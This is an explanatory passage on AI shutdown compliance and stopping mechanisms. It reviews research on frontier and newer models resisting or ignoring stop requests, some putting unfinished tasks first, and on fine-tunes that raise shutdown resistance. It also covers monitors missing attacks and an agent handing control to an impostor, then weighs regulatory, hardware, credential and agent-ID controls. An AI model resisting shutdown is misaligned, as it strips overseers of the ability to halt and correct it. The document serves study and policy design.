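The best-known test of compliance is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and a command for fetching the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that its next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the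 model still answered later problems.

The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An added instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction made clear that it should shut down even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

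In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that unclear instructions caused the resistance. The team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The team used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting any response other than immediately running the command as non-compliance.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
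|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and running the command is the way to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

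OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in at least 500 runs each. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication in which the clearer instructions removed resistance in o4-mini. It cautioned that this result doesn't rule out resistance returning.

The artificial setting may also have affected the results. Google DeepMind found that in 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs under the original instructions, the model's written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. With an advance warning, there were fewer non-compliant runs, and 89% of them mentioned this possibility. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which continuing caused no significant harm, and that most of the resistance to explicit instructions came from one of the thirteen models.

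According to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*, Palisade's researchers replied that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often don't eliminate it, and that AI models will often face conflicting instructions in the real world. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own setup, and they worked less well than DeepMind's wording. The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’* reported that Palisade has acknowledged that nobody has a robust explanation for the behaviour.

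A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that reasons about how to finish its work may conclude that it should avoid shutdown. The commenter added that an explicit instruction can override that conclusion, but developers can't write one for every harmful step that would help an agent finish a job. One of the researchers replied that a model's attempt to finish one assigned task is not evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

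This argument is mostly about motive, which matters a lot for predicting what future models will do. For someone who has to stop an agent today, how often models resist shutdown matters more, and both sides' results show that a few sentences in the prompt can change that enormously. A firm could easily recreate the conflict between finishing a task and allowing shutdown by telling its purchasing assistant to finish every order before the end of the day. A test that used the developer's most carefully worded prompt wouldn't show how the assistant responds under the firm's prompt.

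Prompts can have equally large effects on other safety behaviour. *History Anchors* (2026) showed four leading models a record of three harmful actions and had them choose the next one. With a neutral system prompt, the models never chose an unsafe action in 100 scenarios. Adding one sentence that asked for consistency with the earlier actions raised the rate of unsafe choices to between 91% and 98%.

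### Newer models on software tasks

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models on software work instead of maths problems. They inserted a request to stop into a record of an agent partway through a task, then checked whether the model's reply ended the work. The six requests included a plain "stop now", a notice that the task was cancelled, and a warning that the token budget was nearly used up. The tasks came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents.

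The agents could also check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their authorised operator. With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, across 63,000 tests in all. The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without the check or any instructions identifying a trusted operator.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
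|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 8.7% | 11.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 11.0% | 3.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 6.7% | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 23.0% |

This comparison comes close to a scaffold experiment on shutdown compliance, because the models, tasks and six basic requests stayed the same while the software and instructions around the model changed. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 complied every time when the check was present but failed to comply in almost a quarter of cases without it. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the instructions. For each request, the researchers interrupted each task at ten points in the main runs but at only one point in the runs without the check,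 so small differences in the table mean little.

Ignoring an unverified stop request can be sensible, because an attacker may have written it, and a model that obeys every stop message is easy to sabotage. Biyani and colleagues hid stop requests in files and query results that agents read while working, where the correct response was to continue. Gemini wrongly stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Fable 5 in one, and Qwen in none. For a firm, a reliable way to verify the operator's instructions may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

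On SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request, so doubts about authority don't explain every failure. Some agents wrote that they were putting unfinished work first.

Compliance also varied between settings. Qwen's rate was 0.9% on SWE-bench, 6.1% on SWE-chat and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench, each of which used a different agent program. The tasks and scoring rules differed too, so these figures can't show how much of the difference came from the agent program.

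The SWE-chat results partly address the objection that the test settings are artificial. Two outside models rated how likely each transcript was to be a test. They gave SWE-chat transcripts with a shutdown request an average of 0.79, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. They scored both benchmarks at about 0.95 or higher. Qwen still failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop in this more realistic setting.

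### Small fine-tunes that change behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model for one narrow job can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o to write insecure code. The resulting model's output included instructions to users to harm themselves and statements of a desire for self-preservation, although the training data contained neither.

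In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on 12 open models. They trained each model separately on 5,400 examples of insecure code and on secure code, with the same number of training steps. Only two models consistently became more misaligned after the insecure training, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. In one pair of runs, the insecure-code version of the larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 3.1 points lower on a ten-point alignment scale than the secure-code version. In another pair, it scored 4.4 points lower.

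They also found that the change often came late. In one DeepSeek run, the model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 with no significant misalignment, and its alignment score then fell sharply. A developer can often avoid the problem by stopping training early, but a test of the finished model's coding skill wouldn't show whether the developer had done so.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring shutdown behaviour. They searched for small, ordinary-looking training sets (about 150 examples each) that produce unexpected behaviour. One behaviour they targeted was "resisting shutdown", such as arguing to stay on or trying to delay the decision when a user announces a shutdown.

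In a follow-up test, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on 540 of these datasets, which targeted 18 different behaviours. Of the datasets that again produced their intended effect, 71% also increased shutdown resistance, whatever behaviour they targeted. An increase counted only if it exceeded what the researchers normally saw after training on 150 random examples of ordinary data.

That figure measures what a model writes in a single reply, with no agent running and nothing to switch off. The researchers think the training made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals. The effects were often modest, and about a third of the datasets did not reproduce their intended effect on retraining. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) likewise describes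 "shutdown avoidance" as arguing against an AI's replacement, for example by citing the risks of a transition.

Reading the training data may not reveal the problem either. When Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict a dataset's side effects, the researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A firm that fine-tunes its assistant on past orders can't safely assume that harmless-looking data won't change the assistant's shutdown behaviour.

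Other work shows that these predictions are uncertain. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with similar overall scores could misbehave in very different ways, so a low average doesn't show that any one behaviour is safe. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. An apparent rapid recovery from misalignment largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

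None of these fine-tuning results shows whether a working agent obeys a stop request. Schreiber and Goldstein included sentence completions about self-preservation, and Domingues and colleagues didn't test shutdown. Their results and those of Ye and colleagues give good reason to repeat a compliance test after fine-tuning, but they don't show how often the test's result would change.

### Whether compute measures the change

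Few of these experiments come with a compute figure, but Ye and colleagues' compute can be estimated from their settings. Their main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained twice on about 150 examples, each no longer than 1,024 tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, one fine-tune used at most about 3×10^15 FLOP. The office-supply firm's fine-tune used roughly 300,000 times as much and was still far below every legal threshold discussed earlier.

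Training times were also short in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a study of unintended behaviour after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning models with 12 and 14 billion parameters took between 28 minutes and about two hours on a single A100 chip, so the longest run would cost about $4 at $2 an hour.

Equal amounts of training can also have very different effects. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their secure and insecure versions of DeepSeek on the same number of examples for the same number of steps. Domingues and colleagues trained matched control models on the same prompts with the same settings, but with harmless answers, and found almost no emergent misalignment in them. In both cases the different effects came from the content of the data, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

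These results support the critics of the EU's one-third rule, who call compute a poor measure of behavioural change. Compute may still help regulators decide who can bear a legal duty, but it isn't a sound basis for concluding that an old safety test still applies.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes a behavioural test that compares the original and modified models' capabilities, or their answers to individual questions. The framework also allows proxies such as the amount of compute or data. For a shutdown law, the comparison should include stop requests during real tasks, because two models could have the same capabilities and still respond differently when told to stop.

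### Changing the scaffold while keeping the model

Experiments on other kinds of safety show that the effect of a scaffold varies widely. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models directly and inside three scaffolds, on measures such as bias, truthfulness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Two scaffolds lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, which splits a question among several model calls and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

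That average combined opposite effects on different models. On the same sycophancy questions, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. This was partly because the scaffold usually left out the answer options when it divided up a multiple-choice question, so most of the model calls involved a different kind of question. A scaffold could lose a stop request in the same way, by passing on the task without the message that cancelled it.

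Agent software can also weaken a model's defences against misuse. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested scientific agents with an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies. Under this attack, GPT-5.5 complied with 2% of harmful requests on its own and 38% to 60% inside agent programs. Another program, however, left compliance with simple harmful requests unchanged or slightly lower. *AgentHazard* (2026) also reports that the same model's safety varied substantially between agent programs.

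Overall success rates can hide these changes. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested a Qwen model on 570 cases in two agent programs. The model succeeded on 75 cases only in one program and on 59 only in the other, so the totals were close even though the outcome differed in almost a quarter of the cases. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026), the mix of actions, such as searching, editing and testing, differed more between agent programs than between two trained versions of a model in the same program.

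These scaffold studies measured harmful answers, bias or task performance, not shutdown compliance. Biyani and colleagues' runs with and without the signature check remain the closest evidence on shutdown compliance. A cleaner experiment would run one model in several agent programs, with the same task and stop request in each, and check whether the process ended.

### What one shutdown test shows about another deployment

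A compliance test gives direct evidence only about the combination of model, prompt and software tested. Even for that combination, 1,000 runs without a failure are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If a model often ignores stop requests in one deployment, that is reason to suspect it will do so in others, but a test without failures is weaker evidence that it will comply elsewhere.

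*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that evaluators test a model in several scaffolds if they want to judge the model itself, and says they can treat the model and scaffold as one system if they want to judge a deployed product. Lawmakers face the same choice when they write rules on shutdown compliance. Testing the model alone would be cheaper and would cover thousands of products at once, but the evidence favours testing the whole system if the aim is to ensure that a particular agent will stop when told.

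External stopping carries over more easily because it doesn't rely on the AI's cooperation. If a developer has shown it can close one customer's account, the same control should work on other accounts, whatever prompts they use. In the prompted deployment, the developer can therefore test its switch once. The firm still needs to check how the assistant responds to a stop request under the firm's own instructions.

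In the fine-tuned deployment, the firm should repeat the compliance test after training, even if the training used little compute. Changing the weights doesn't affect the firm's ability to switch off the rented servers, as long as the assistant can't restart them or alter their controls.

In the scaffolded deployment, the system can fail to stop even when a model complies perfectly. Suppose the first model answers a stop request by ending its work. If the agent program mistakes that reply for a failed call, it will send the unfinished order to the second company's model, perhaps without the stop request. The firm has to test the whole program with both models available and confirm at the supplier that no new orders arrive.

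## Proposals to regulate the company, the hardware or several stopping points

A firm can test whether it can stop its own agent, but few laws require it to have that ability. Perez reviewed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company safety policies. He found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act.

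In California, a company that licenses out a generative AI system must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to add the required marking to its output. The system keeps running for everyone else. Only the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. None of the forty instruments covers the servers, chips or electricity that an agent needs.

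The count slightly understates the extent of the law. Thirteen of the forty are very similar US state statutes about companion chatbots. About a dozen more are international texts, standards and company commitments, most of which have no legal force.

### What stopped AI in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study draws on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and excluded another 187 because AI had played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. He didn't count a later apology, patch or lawsuit as a stop.

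Built-in technical cutoffs produced only 32 of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew or suspended their own systems in 76 cases, as Microsoft did within a day when its Tay chatbot began posting racist messages in 2016. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, while platforms and cloud companies cut off the other 34.

Perez asked what had been missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. In 340, someone had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of those cases and technology in 126. For agentic systems, however, technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

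That last figure is of limited use for judging office assistants, because Perez's definition of "agentic" includes self-driving cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents. A car that fails to detect a lorry needs better sensors or software before it can stop in time, whereas a firm can usually close a misbehaving purchasing agent if someone notices the problem. The breakdown was also exploratory, since Perez had not included it in his preregistered hypotheses.

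The two language models that classified the incidents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, worked separately from the database's summary and up to eight reports on each incident. They agreed on:

- whether to keep the incident in 91% of cases
- what had stopped the system, if anything, in 80%
- whether a stop had been feasible in 60%

Perez settled the disagreements using rules he had set beforehand and, in some cases, his own judgement. He also re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

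The finding that most harmful systems kept running is well supported. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 83% involved no stop. This figure can't be used as a rate for AI in general, because an agent that someone stops in time may never make the news.

The finding about missing legal authority is weaker. Perez reports no agreement rate for the choice between "legal" and "technical", and one of his rules automatically classed deepfakes and similar content on platforms as a legal gap. Both models' explanations referred to that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Moving all 249 to "technical" would cut the legal share from 80% to 41%. Perez's check moved only the 78 cases that the rule had settled after a disagreement, and left the legal share at 68%.

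### Perez's plan for several stopping points

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Stopping the agent at one place can leave work running at another, so his proposal would require whoever controls each place to maintain a way to stop the agent there and to use it when ordered.

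He would also give an agency emergency power to order cloud companies, model hosts and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to interrupt a specified activity when this is needed to prevent serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and state the conditions for restarting. The order would expire after a short period unless renewed. The June export-control letter gave Anthropic no conditions for restarting, and H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date.

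More stopping points also give impostors more chances to issue a false command. In one case Perez cites, an agent deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. He would require the system to verify who sent a stop command and whether that person is authorized to give it, using controls the agent can't change.

The plan would also give people outside the developer more access to evidence. In the EU, the company using a high-risk system could see the provider's test documents and would report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. If that company provided credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. Independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to inspect models. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting evaluators work inside their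 companies, but only by contract.

Because some stops will fail, Perez also wants limits on the damage. Equipment controlled by an agent would need a manual stop that anyone present could use. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to keep a minimum service going without the AI. Some irreversible actions would take effect only after a delay, such as a hold on a payment before it settles. Essential records would be stored where the agent couldn't alter them.

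### Three other units to regulate

Other proposals concentrate on the company, the chips or the individual agent. The table shows what a stop would involve for each.

| Unit | What halts | Who acts | Cost to bystanders | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Any AI the company runs, including internal models | The company, by choice or under an order | Up to all of its customers | Smaller companies, downloaded weights, customers' agent programs |
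| Chips | All AI computing on those chips | Whoever issues the licences | Everyone whose work shares the chips | Older chips; agent programs on ordinary processors |
| Agent and its credentials | One agent's access to models and services | The firm using it, or the services it calls | Small if the agent has its own credentials | Unidentified agents, unknown credentials, completed actions |

### The company

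Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model's training compute is a poor guide to its danger. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A company could also run hundreds of small models together. They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight.

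Their paper proposes a way to decide whom to regulate but doesn't recommend a duty to be able to shut AI down. A legislature could add one by requiring a covered company to be able to halt any AI it runs, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The duty would include the $1,400 fine-tuned versions that SB 1047's wording may have left out, and the internal models whose status is unclear under H.R. 9917.

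The disruption to bystanders would depend on what the regulator ordered. It could tell the company to close one account or withdraw one product. But if it had lost confidence in the company's safety procedures altogether, it might order the company to stop everything. That would disrupt far more people than Anthropic's withdrawal in June, when its older models kept running.

A developer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They have no good answer for a future in which companies well behind the leaders can build dangerous models. Lowering the threshold would cover more of those companies but lose much of the proposal's appeal, which is that regulators would have only a handful of firms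 to watch.

### The computing hardware

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Each AI chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block would control something the chip needs, such as part of its addition or data routing, and would work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
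2. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. Because there are thousands of blocks, an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks, each with about 40,000 transistors, would take up only 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with a design that puts enforcement in a single protected processor. One processor is easier to shield physically, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole mechanism.

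Petrie chose chips that stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to stolen chips in a shielded building with no internet connection. His main concern is a secret project using more than 10,000 chips without permission. A runaway office agent is a different problem because its model runs on chips with a valid licence.

Withholding a licence would also be a slow way to stop a system. Petrie suggests licences that last for days so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users, but a dangerous system could then also keep running for days. Because the allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, a lightly used chip could run even longer.

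Withholding a chip's licence could do bystanders a great deal of harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that one piece of hardware can process requests from different agents together. An authoriser therefore couldn't use a chip licence to stop one customer's agent and spare the others. The chips would also never run again if an attacker destroyed every copy of the authorisation keys. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places and requiring several parties to approve each use.

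Perez leaves open who the authoriser should be, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries. He sees an advantage in reversing the default, because a company would no longer decide alone whether a danger justified stopping. The authoriser would still need good evidence, or it might simply renew every licence.

The blocks would go into future chips, so they wouldn't cover the many chips already in use. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed similar licences in 2024. It suggested that countries with access to the technology would have to coordinate to get the controls into all cutting-edge chips, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. If they succeeded, an authoriser could eventually stop even a downloaded model, which its original developer can't do.

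### The individual agent and its credentials

Two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an identifier for each instance, which is roughly one user's session with an AI system. The ID could record who runs the agent, list past incidents and link to any other agents it started, so that an investigator who found one harmful agent could trace the others.

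Existing access keys don't identify an agent across companies. For example, the key that an AI office assistant uses with its supplier doesn't identify it to the company hosting its model. With a shared ID, both companies could recognise the agent, refuse its requests and contact whoever is responsible for it.

An ID doesn't halt anything by itself, and it helps only if other companies check it. Chan and colleagues also recommend that services continue to admit agents without IDs, perhaps with limits on how many requests they can make. That avoids shutting out legitimate users while the technology is new, but it also lets people easily avoid the system by running agents without IDs. An attacker might also use another agent's ID unless services can verify that it belongs to the agent presenting it.

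In their later paper, Chan and colleagues discuss separate channels for agents, which would let a supplier block automated orders while employees kept ordering by hand. They also propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions. A company could benefit from rollbacks even if few others adopted them.

Some companies already sell or use controls at this level. In September 2026, Axios described "Agent Kill Switch", a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the stop works even if the agent tries to evade it. That presumably depends on the product covering every credential, including any password an employee has pasted into a program.

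This approach usually affects fewer bystanders than an account suspension under H.R. 9917, which could cut off all of a start-up's customers. But someone still has to notice which agent is misbehaving. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced a procedure in which an AI monitor alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring detected eight of the attacks every time and never detected 20 others.

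### Stopping the scaffolded office assistant

Suppose the scaffolded assistant misreads a stock list and plans 40 orders of printer paper at $300 each. By the time an employee notices the mistake, the supplier has accepted 10 orders, one of which repeats every week. Five more are in the agent program's queue, ready to send. A model has not yet written the other 25. The program has a supplier login and a company card, and its cloud server restarts it automatically after a crash.

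When the first developer cuts off the firm's account, the second company's model writes the remaining 25 orders. Meanwhile, the program sends the five queued orders without calling any model. All 40 orders go through and cost $12,000, and the repeat order adds $300 a week.

| Stop used alone | What happens next | Orders accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First developer cuts off access | The second model takes over and the queue empties | 40 |
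| Both developers cut off access at once | The five queued orders still go out | 15 |
| Firm closes the program but leaves automatic restart on | The server restarts it and the work resumes | 40 |
| Firm closes the program and turns off automatic restart | The queue and the unwritten orders stay where they are | 10 |
| Supplier revokes the login | The supplier rejects new orders, but the program may use the card elsewhere | 10, plus any placed elsewhere |
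| Authoriser withholds chip licences | The models probably finish before the allowance runs out | Probably 40 |

Closing the program properly comes close to solving the problem, but an order may already be on its way to the supplier. The firm may also have forgotten a backup copy of the program on another server. A reliable stop would therefore combine several steps:

1. The supplier revokes the assistant's login and the bank blocks its card, so that no copy of the program can use them.
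2. The firm closes the program, turns off automatic restart and looks for other copies.
3. The firm saves the records it needs to investigate, then deletes the five queued orders so that they don't go out when the program runs again.
4. The firm and the supplier compare records, cancel the repeat order and cancel or return the 10 orders already accepted.

Neither model developer has to do anything, although SB 1047 and H.R. 9917 focus on such companies. Cutting off both models would be a useful extra precaution if the firm couldn't find every copy of the program. The first step would also stop employees from ordering if they shared the assistant's login and card. Giving the assistant its own credentials would easily prevent that.

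The firm is the natural coordinator, and one employee with the right permissions could complete most of the steps in minutes. If the mistake happens on a Saturday and nobody at the firm answers, outsiders would have to work out which credentials, servers and models the assistant uses. The supplier sees the orders, the bank sees the payments, the cloud company sees a running program, and each developer sees only the requests that reach its own model. An outside coordinator would need at least the supplier, the bank and the cloud company to act, and might first have to establish that all three were dealing with the same agent, which a shared agent ID would make much easier.

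Voluntary cooperation may not be enough. Perez cites the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but nobody could compel them to act. He proposes an interruption plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every party whose help would be needed to stop a system. His emergency power wouldn't apply to an agent buying printer paper, because the harm isn't serious enough. For a more dangerous purchasing agent, a legislature would have to make clear that the power covered suppliers and banks, because Perez doesn't name them among the infrastructure companies.

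A binding plan makes sense for an agent that orders drugs for a hospital. For an office assistant, negotiating one with two model developers, a supplier and a bank could easily cost more than the unwanted paper. The firm could instead keep an up-to-date list of the assistant's credentials, servers and models, and make sure someone with the authority to disable them is always on call.
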